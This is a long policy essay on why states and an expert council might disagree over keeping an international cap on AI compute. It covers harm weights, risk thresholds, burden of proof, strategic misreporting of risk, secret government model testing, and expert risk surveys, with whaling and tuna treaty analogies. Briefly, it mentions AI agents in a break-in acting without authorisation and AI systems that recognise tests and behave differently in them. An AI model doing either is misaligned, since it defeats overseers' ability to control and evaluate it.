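People who lose their jobs know it and can vote. Official statistics record job losses, and newspapers report large layoffs. When safety rules prevent a loss of control, the public sees no comparable evidence, so the government gets little credit. If employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, political pressure over job loss may also be greater than AI's actual effect warrants.

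The workers most at risk from AI, such as lawyers and programmers, may also have more political influence than the factory workers affected by earlier automation. The United Nations Panel observes that the occupations most exposed to AI are unusually concentrated among skilled, well-paid workers, and that this may "invert the politics of automation".

Timing has a similar effect. Suppose a government discounts future harms by 10% a year, an invented rate. A harm two years away then counts for 83% as much as the same harm today, and one 25 years away for 9%. Finke's council might look 25 years ahead without discounting. If the government expects job loss in two years and catastrophe in 25, its discounting makes job loss about nine times more important relative to catastrophe than it is for the council. The two could still agree about how bad each event would be when it happened.

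Workforces also differ in their exposure to AI. The Panel cites International Monetary Fund research that found jobs in emerging and developing economies less exposed. In Latin America, exposure is concentrated among educated city dwellers in formal employment. A government whose people mostly farm or trade informally has less reason to fear office automation, though there are exceptions among developing countries, such as the Philippines, where many people work in call centres for foreign companies. Countries that raise much of their revenue from taxes on labour also have reason to worry, because AI may shift income from workers to the owners of a few firms, possibly abroad.

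The Panel warns that economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not hold where two thirds of the world's workers live. A speaker in a United Nations transcript said more broadly that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured. A council that relied on the available studies could estimate job loss well for the United States but poorly for Rwanda. The council and the Rwandan government would then seem to disagree about how much weight to give job loss, although the government would simply be right about its own labour market.

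Finally, states that buy AI see its risks differently from states that build it. A buyer depends on systems that it can't inspect and that a foreign government may withdraw. The buyer may also be less protected against misuse. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training material, and that existing safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as mobile payment scams in East Africa. For such a country, fraud could matter more than either of the harms in Finke's example.

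The builders' priorities are clearest in the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, a White House adviser at the Global Dialogue emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. This emphasis may reflect a wish to stay ahead of China as well as a low weight on harm. The Straits Times reports that President Trump told the UN in September that people had vastly overblown the risks of AI, and that he has called those risks a "hoax". Taken literally, that is a claim about how likely harm is, so evidence might still change his mind.

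### How events could shift the weights

The weight a government gives to each harm may change between signing a treaty and voting on whether to relax it. If job prospects for young Americans keep worsening in occupations exposed to AI, more voters will know someone affected, and a US government may treat job loss as the main reason for keeping a cap. A Danish government that sees no such effect would feel less pressure to do so. Both countries belong to NATO, so in Finke's scenario both would be parties to the treaty, and their governments would read the same council report with different concerns.

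Incidents with AI agents may push in the other direction. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about how likely agents are to act without authorisation, so it should first change estimates of probability. It could also change the weight given to loss of control if it turned an abstract idea into something voters ask about. Governments have certainly become more interested in AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, whereas only five had done so four years earlier. The Straits Times describes mounting concern among leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America after several safety breaches. But many delegations asked who benefits from AI, who bears the risks and who is accountable. These questions are as much about how benefits, risks and responsibility are distributed as about how large the danger is.

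### Counting only one's own citizens

These shares can lead a council and a government to disagree widely even if they have identical values and beliefs. Suppose both apply the earlier rule with a caution factor of 1, but the council counts everyone in the world while the government counts only its own citizens.

Let p again be the probability of catastrophe, H its harm to the whole world, and B the world's benefit from lifting the cap. The council keeps the cap if

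pH > B, or p > B/H

A state that would suffer a share s of the harm and receive a share b of the benefit keeps it if

p × sH > bB, or p > (b/s) × B/H

Here b is only the state's share of the benefit, not the whole benefit as in the earlier rule. The state therefore needs a probability b/s times as high as the council does before it wants the cap. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.04, that is 12.5 times as high.

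In the worked example, H was 1,000 for the council and B was 20, so the council's threshold is 2% if we leave job loss aside. The table applies the formula to that threshold. All the shares are invented, although 4% is roughly the American share of world population.

| | Share of benefit (b) | Share of harm (s) | b/s | Keeps the cap above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Leading builder | 0.5 | 0.04 | 12.5 | 25% |
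| All other states together | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% |
| One buyer of AI | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.5% |

If scientists put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, the council and the buyer would keep the cap, but the builder would lift it. At 1.5%, the council would lift it and the buyer would object. The shares of all states add up to one, so if the ratio is above one for some states, it must be below one for others. A council that counts everybody will therefore seem too cautious to the states that gain most and too permissive to many of the rest, whichever scientists advise it.

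A party's share can also differ from one harm to another. The council originally counted 20 units for catastrophe and 2 for job loss. Suppose the builder would suffer 4% of the harm from catastrophe but 30% of the harm from job loss, because AI replaces its office workers first. For the builder, catastrophe then contributes 0.8 units and job loss 0.6, so the two harms are almost equally important even though it accepts all the council's figures. A party can therefore care more about unemployment than the council does, as in Finke's example, without having different values.

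### How large the gap would be in practice

The ratio of 12.5 depends on a very unequal division of the gains. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, but other countries benefit too. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, most of them outside the United States. If the US share of the benefits matched its share of world output, about a quarter, the ratio would be a little over six. An agreement to share the gains would reduce the ratio further and raise the thresholds of the states that received a share.

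Governments may also care about foreigners. If the builder counts a foreigner as one tenth of a citizen, it counts 0.55 of the benefit (its own half plus a tenth of the other half) and 0.136 of the harm, so the ratio falls from 12.5 to about 4. If it counts a foreigner as half a citizen, the ratio falls to 1.4. Even modest concern for other countries removes most of the disagreement. A state that depends on trade with those countries, or fears retaliation from them, may act as if it had this concern.

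Experts also increasingly name the same dangers, which is another reason to expect less conflict. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the lists of risks converging, partly because of the reports by the Panel and by Bengio and colleagues. Both reports include disruption of labour markets, biological threats and effects on personal autonomy. Parties are therefore less likely to accuse the council of ignoring their main worries.

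States can share a list of risks and still weight them very differently, as State A and State B show. Governments also seem to agree on different things than the experts do. After the Geneva meeting, which drew delegations from 163 countries according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, its two co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, weighed against its wider implications; the gaps in capacity between countries; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions job loss or loss of control by name.

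## Different degrees of caution

Finke's second premise was that the parties together may be "less or more conservative" than the council. Several attitudes can make a government more cautious, and only some would change with better evidence.

### The stopping threshold

One can measure caution by the probability of catastrophe at which someone would stop. Suppose that further AI development brings a gain G if no catastrophe happens and a loss L if one does. If the probability of catastrophe is p, development is worth the risk on average as long as

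(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L)

When the loss is 99 times the gain, a decision-maker who applies no extra caution has a threshold of 1%. A more cautious decision-maker multiplies the loss by the caution factor from the worked example. With a factor of 10, the loss counts as 990 times the gain and the threshold falls to 1 in 991, or about 0.1%. If scientists put the probability of the loss at 0.5%, the first decision-maker would continue and the second would stop, although neither disputes the estimate.

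(The earlier rule gave the council a threshold of 2%, job loss aside. Here it would be 1.96%, because a catastrophe now cancels the gain as well.)

The parties also have to decide whether the threshold applies to each increase in the cap or to all the increases together. If the cap rises in steps, as Finke expects, ten increases that each carry a 0.9% risk would all fall below a 1% threshold, but together they carry a risk of 8.6%. A party that weighs risk against gain may find that acceptable, since the gains add up too, but one that refuses to run a total risk above 1%, whatever the gain, would have to stop after the first increase. Two parties could therefore both agree to "1%" in the treaty and then disagree about whether it allows the second increase.

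Experts have not agreed on a threshold that a council could adopt. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but not on what the justification should be. The candidates included expert opinion, people's preferences, cost-benefit analysis and the thresholds of other industries. Participants also thought that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking, so a council with an agreed threshold might still be unable to tell whether the world had crossed it. The survey defined a threshold as the point at which an AI system needs further safeguards. Stopping is a more drastic step, so experts might agree even less on a threshold for it.

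### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Economists can derive caution factors close to 10 from risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. They usually explain risk aversion by assuming that extra income matters less the more one already has. If a country might gain 10% of its income or lose 90%, the loss would matter more than nine times as much as the gain, because it would take away food and medicine, while the gain would mostly add comforts.

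The table gives the stopping threshold for a country that would gain 10% of its income if all went well.

| How much extra income matters | Threshold if a catastrophe destroys 90% of income | Threshold if it destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | 10% | 9.2% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Every doubling counts half as much as the one before | 1.0% | 0.09% |

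The last row amounts to a caution factor of 11 for the smaller loss and 110 for the larger. A single caution factor is a simplification because risk aversion matters most for the worst outcomes.

The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. With the attitude in the second row, people in his model would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for very large gains in consumption. With the attitude in the third row, they would accept far less risk. Economists regularly assume either attitude, so two competent advisers could give opposite advice about a cap without disagreeing about AI.

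Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, whereas risk aversion applies even when the odds are known. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because anyone who thinks red has less than a 50% chance must think black has more.

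Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker considers every probability that the evidence leaves open and judges each option by the least favourable one. Suppose the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1%, but the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 5%. If the threshold is 2%, a government that goes by the best estimate will lift the cap, while an ambiguity-averse government will use 5% and keep the cap. If the top of the range is always five times the best estimate, the ambiguity-averse government in effect applies a threshold of 0.4% to the best estimate.

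A study that narrowed the range to between 0.8% and 1.2% would change the second government's vote even though the best estimate stayed at 1%. It would not change the vote of a government that considers a 1% risk too high. An expert body that serves both governments should therefore report the range as well as the best estimate.

Bengio's advice at the July briefing resembles ambiguity aversion. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that nobody knows whether AI progress will stall or accelerate, so decision-makers need choices that hold up in every plausible scenario. But unknown odds are not always a reason for a cap, because a government may be just as unsure what would happen under one, for instance whether a state outside the agreement would take the lead.

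### The burden of proof

Suppose a developer runs 100 realistic trials of a method for controlling AI and sees no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a failure rate above about 3%, but a rate of 2% remains quite possible. Suppose everyone also agrees that a rate above 1% is unacceptable. The trials don't show whether the rate is above or below that threshold, so development would continue under a rule that allows it until someone shows it to be dangerous, but stop under a rule that forbids it until someone shows it to be safe. To satisfy the second rule, the developer would need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 3,000 if the threshold were 0.1%. Real trials provide weaker evidence than these figures assume, since some AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

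Governments assign the burden of proof differently for different products. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to justify any restriction on chemicals already in use. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. A court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

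A treaty can assign the burden of proof implicitly, through its rules for changing a cap. If a council must approve every increase, those who want the increase have to persuade it. Finke also considers a cap that expires on a fixed date unless the parties vote to extend it, which would put the burden on those who want to keep it. In another variant, the council would judge solutions to a list of technical problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The council might ask for progress on AI systems with provable safety guarantees, which would be a very demanding version of "forbidden until shown safe".

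The UN Panel avoids choosing between the two rules. Its September brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, according to the United Nations press release. Supporters of either rule could cite that position. Bengio's own statement on the preliminary report is closer to the rule that developers must prove safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to stop only for someone who already accepts that rule.

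### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers use the term "precautionary principle" for acting before there is full proof, and it covers rules of very different strength. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a weak version, states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, and a government with almost any stopping threshold could accept it.

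The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the charter, an activity "should not proceed" if its potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Nobody fully understands the effects of a new technology, so on a literal reading, almost no evidence of harm would be needed to stop one, and its developer would have to prove it safe.

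The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because regulation and inaction both create risks. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Keeping a drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, especially vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others. A compute cap could also create risks by delaying medical advances or giving a state outside the agreement time to catch up with its members.

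Stephen Gardiner replies in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to cases where it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He takes three conditions for such cases from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic.

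Loss of control arguably meets the first and third of Rawls's conditions, but the parties will differ on the second, which is that they care little about the gains they would give up. A government that expects more powerful AI to lift its people out of poverty cares a great deal about those gains, so Gardiner's principle would not require it to keep a cap. A rich country that is content with what it has might meet all the conditions.

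Daniel Steel's answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) is more general. Anyone who invokes the principle must say how serious a harm has to be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. They must then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. Suppose the standard is a scientifically plausible route to human extinction. Unrestricted AI development might meet that standard, while a delay in new medicines caused by a cap would not, so the principle supports the cap without also forbidding it. If enforcing the cap could plausibly lead to nuclear war, its supporters might need a milder cap or a stricter standard of evidence. Steel would choose the precaution with the smallest drawbacks from those that pass.

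Gardiner and Steel show that a precautionary principle can be coherent. Sunstein disagrees with them less than it appears, because he accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But these arguments don't establish how plausible a disaster must be to justify precaution. An advisory body and a state could both adopt Steel's principle and still disagree about that threshold.

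### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations Panel's preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late for action to help. Ressa told reporters that policy fails when policymakers wait for evidence and also when they act without it, and that mistakes with AI are not always reversible. Bengio gave the example of research on jobs, where a study takes one or two years and AI has become more capable by the time the study appears.

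Guterres introduced the same report and told governments "do not wait". That advice is reasonable for someone who needs little evidence before acting, or who thinks delay is especially dangerous. A government that needs more evidence could accept everything in the report and still decide that the evidence did not yet justify costly limits.

A compute cap changes the problem, because evidence can then accumulate while the limit is in place. Suppose that keeping the cap for another year costs 5% of the eventual gain, and that research during the year will reveal for certain whether lifting it would lead to catastrophe. Lifting the cap now is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Waiting is worth (1 − p) × 0.95G, since the parties will lift the cap only if it is safe to do so. Waiting is therefore better if

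pL > 0.05(1 − p)G

With a loss 99 times the gain, this holds whenever p is above about 0.05%, a twentieth of the original threshold, even though the caution factor is still 1. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that keeping a choice open has extra value when a decision is irreversible and people will know more later.

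A party that expects rapid progress in safety research may thus look much more cautious than one that expects little, although they disagree only about a fact. The second party may be right, because nobody can fully test how a more powerful system behaves without building it, which the cap prevents. If the parties learn nothing from a year under the cap, they lose 5% of the gain and their threshold goes back to 1%.

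### Whether expert bodies lean one way

Scientists usually want strong evidence before they make a claim. Caution about claims can conflict with caution about danger, because people remain exposed to a hazard while scientists wait for enough evidence to announce it.

The UN Panel, for example, requires consensus. Ressa called its preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and, according to The National, said the Panel chose this cautious approach deliberately. The report's disclaimer describes a somewhat looser standard than unanimity, since no member is expected to endorse every point.

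The best-known argument that such norms bias experts comes from climate science. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues responded to sceptics who had accused climate scientists of alarmism. They argued that scientists had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's assessments of physical science. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Their cases included ozone depletion over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

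In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because the published research did not support an estimate. A reader who looked only at the numbers would have assumed that these changes would add nothing, when the scientists meant that the amount was unknown.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this. Brysse and colleagues offered the norms only as possible causes, and also noted some over-predictions, though these were less frequent. For global temperature, the record does not show a strong bias. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were after the researchers adjusted for differences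 between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The IPCC has also overstated risks, most famously when it said in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

The World Health Organization consults expert committees before it declares an international emergency. Critics said it overreacted to swine flu in 2009. But in 2014 it did not declare the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an emergency until August, months after the outbreak came to light, and an independent panel later criticised the delay.

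The UN Panel has been mixed in its tone on AI risk. On 21 September 2026, at an event in New York, several members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. One member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yet the press release for the Panel's brief, dated the same day, stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Finke's council would consist of AI safety specialists, who might be more alarmed than a general panel because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter that field.

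The effect of a consensus rule also depends on what the experts must agree about. Disagreement on the UN Panel keeps warnings out of its reports. If Finke's council needed consensus to approve a higher cap, disagreement would keep the current cap in place. The same scientists could therefore seem complacent on the panel and overcautious on the council.

### The whaling moratorium

States in two existing treaty bodies have overruled their scientists in opposite directions. The member states of the International Whaling Commission regulate whaling under a 1946 convention. In 1982 they voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, although the commission's scientific committee had not recommended a blanket ban. They committed to reviewing the decision by 1990, based on the best scientific advice.

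The committee then developed a method for calculating safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. It allows no catch from a stock that has fallen below 54% of its original size, and it aims to keep stocks at about 72%. The scientists tested it in simulations of a century of whaling, including cases with inaccurate data. They recommended it unanimously in 1993, but the Commission did not adopt it that year. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking in his letter what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous recommendations "with such contempt". The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

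Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, though it later returned. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection that exempted it from the moratorium. Japan left the Commission in 2019.

The members' greater caution explains some of this. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham calculate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that Soviet fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales during the twentieth century than they reported. A safe catch limit protects whales only if whalers respect it, and the members never agreed on an inspection system to go with the procedure.

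But caution alone doesn't explain why many members wanted no commercial whaling, however large the stocks became. A government that was only more cautious than the scientists would probably have asked for smaller catches. When the Commission created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean in 1994, it banned commercial whaling there "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. In 2018 the members voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity.

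The members were also inconsistent in how much risk of depletion they accepted. In the early 1990s they let Indigenous hunters in Alaska take a few dozen bowhead whales a year from a population of about 7,500. They allowed no commercial catch of Antarctic minke whales, which the scientific committee then estimated at about 760,000, though later surveys suggested about 515,000. Someone who cared only about the risk of depletion would have been more willing to allow a small minke hunt than the bowhead hunt.

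The weights that members gave to different values explain the pattern better. Members valued the hunters' subsistence and culture more than commercial profit, and some governments objected to killing whales in itself, which a calculation of stock sizes leaves out. In 1978, an Australian government inquiry under Sir Sydney Frost had recommended an end to whaling, partly on ethical grounds. Self-interest also played a part, since most of the opponents no longer had a whaling industry and lost little by refusing. These governments resemble State A, which still refused to lift the cap after safety research had satisfied the council.

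### The bluefin tuna quota

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas sets catch limits for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. In 2006 its scientific committee warned that the stock might collapse and recommended measures that it expected to reduce catches to about 15,000 tonnes a year. The member states set the limit for 2007 at 29,500 tonnes, and the scientists later estimated that the actual catch was about 61,000 tonnes. Hurry, Hayashi and Maguire (2008), in an independent review that the commission had ordered, reported that the fishery's management was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

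A less cautious state might knowingly accept a higher chance of collapse in return for more fish, but these states fell short of their own stated level of caution as well as the scientists'. Their recovery plan aimed to rebuild the stock by 2022 with a probability above 50%, which is not a strict standard, and the scientists thought the plan was unlikely to meet it.

Interest is the more convincing explanation. The European Union held about 57% of the quota, and its fleets could catch far more than their share. Each state kept the income from its own catch but shared the losses from depletion with the others, like the leading builder of AI in the earlier calculation. Boat owners also had loans to repay, which gave governments a reason to value the current year's catch more than catches in the 2020s. That reason concerns weights, but it is hard to separate from interest because the same people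 benefited.

In 2009 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. That November the tuna commission cut the limit for 2010 to 13,500 tonnes, within the range of 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes that its scientists had advised. The proposed ban failed in March 2010. Governments' attitudes to risk are unlikely to have changed much in three years, but when the commission set the limit, ignoring its scientists risked a trade ban.

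The tuna stock recovered, and the catch limit for 2023 was 40,570 tonnes, more than the quota that had alarmed the scientists in 2006. Governments may have risked depleting tuna partly because a depleted stock can recover, so they might be more careful with a technology whose worst outcome is permanent.

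## Interests, secret information and distrust of the experts

The states that overfished bluefin tuna did so openly, since anyone could compare their quota with the scientists' advice. A government could also hide its reasons for disagreeing with experts. It might privately accept their estimate but dispute it in public, or it might reject the estimate because of evidence it will not show them. Finke's two reasons for disagreement, different weights and different caution, cover neither case.

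### Evidence a state will not share

The United States has set up a way to gather secret evidence about frontier AI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they can decline because the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

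The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Latham & Watkins expects that developers will have to ask the government whether their models qualify. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with other governments or an international expert body.

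Suppose that the council and the US government both put the probability that lifting a cap leads to catastrophe at 2%, and the government then runs a secret test on the latest model. If lifting the cap would be catastrophic, the model fails the test 80% of the time, and otherwise it fails 10% of the time. A failure raises the government's estimate to 14%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.5%. The council stays at 2% in both cases. (A real test of hacking ability would reveal much less about catastrophe.)

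The government may not have to publish the test to end the disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if neither reveals any evidence. The government could announce "14%", but the council would raise its own estimate only if it believed the announcement was honest.

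### Reporting a lower risk than one believes

In the earlier calculation, the leading builder of AI would keep the cap only if the probability of catastrophe were above 25%, and the council would keep it only if the probability were above 2%. If the builder believes the probability is 5%, it wants the cap lifted, but an honest report could lead the council to keep it. The builder would do better to report 1%. The buyer of AI, whose threshold is 0.5%, is tempted to exaggerate the risk. If it believes the probability is 1%, it wants the cap kept, but has to claim more than 2% for the council to keep it.

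Expert bodies have been misled in this way before. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation explained the Chernobyl accident to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The Soviet Union had a reason to blame them, because it was running other reactors of the same type. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had already shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The agency's safety advisory group depended on the Soviet account and largely accepted it. In 1992 the group published a revision, INSAG-7, that gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design.

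A council could test whether a government's risk estimate is sincere or a bargaining position by checking whether it changes when the deal does. If the other parties offer the government a share of the gains from AI, it should accept a higher risk, but its estimate of the risk should stay the same. If the estimate drops from 3% to 1% the week after the offer, the first figure was probably a bargaining position. A council could also collect sealed estimates before the talks begin, when governments know less about which answer will help them.

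President Trump publicly dismisses the risks of AI, yet his administration created the classified tests and made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. These measures suggest that officials take at least some dangers seriously. But both concern hacking, so they don't show that the president is insincere when he dismisses the risk of losing control of AI.

The council could also ask for forecasts of events in the near future, such as next year's losses from cybercrime, and score them. The scores would reveal a habit of understating risk, but the penalty for a single false figure would be tiny. Under the usual scoring rule, which squares the error, a government that believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% expects to add only 0.0016 to its penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

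None of these checks would identify a government that sincerely believes what suits its interests. A ministry that hears about AI mainly from AI companies may really believe the 1% figure, and would then give the same figure in a sealed estimate.

### States that cannot test for themselves

Most governments could not check a figure that an AI developer gave them. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Other governments have to trust the developer, its home government or an international body.

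Even the American government has depended on the developers' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave a US standards agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

An international panel may not be much of an independent check either. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, observe that the UN Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A minister could therefore hear the same test result from the company, Washington and the Panel, and mistake it for three separate findings.

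A state that can't test models may disagree with a council merely because it doesn't fully trust the council. Suppose the state had estimated the probability of catastrophe at 4%, and the council reports that it has fallen to 0.1%. The state thinks the report is equally likely to be sound or worthless, so its new estimate is halfway between the two figures, at 2.05%. If it used the council's own threshold of 2%, the state would still vote to keep the cap.

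### Which experts one asks

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

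AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the 19,874 addresses contacted produced a response, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the places AI Impacts sampled. Respondents split almost evenly over which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

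Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which counts against the concern that people with strong opinions might be keener to respond. Critics also complain that asking about extinction in this way already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports.

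The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked a narrower question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its panel of AI experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers for two scenarios:

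| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A lower threshold for "catastrophe" gives much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. It counted a million deaths or a loss of US$100 billion (less than 0.1% of the world's annual output) as a catastrophe. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, including inequality and unemployment. A council drawn from these experts might worry about jobs almost as much as State A does.

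Other surveys don't collect probabilities. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers on whether a self-improving AI system could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. A council could not compare those answers with a 2% threshold, since a researcher who puts the risk at 1% may still call it very plausible.

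Estimates of AI risk depend on which experts are asked, as well as on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the subject worries people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn about it. The second effect can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The audience was not a panel of experts, and the question differed slightly from the one AI Impacts had asked, but a call for volunteers to serve on an AI safety council might attract similar people.

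A government that wanted a particular answer could find qualified people to give it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

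### Forecasters who argued and barely moved

Specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about AI risk after long discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes about 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the risks under discussion. They made forecasts on 59 questions, first alone and then in groups, and typically spent dozens of hours doing so. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

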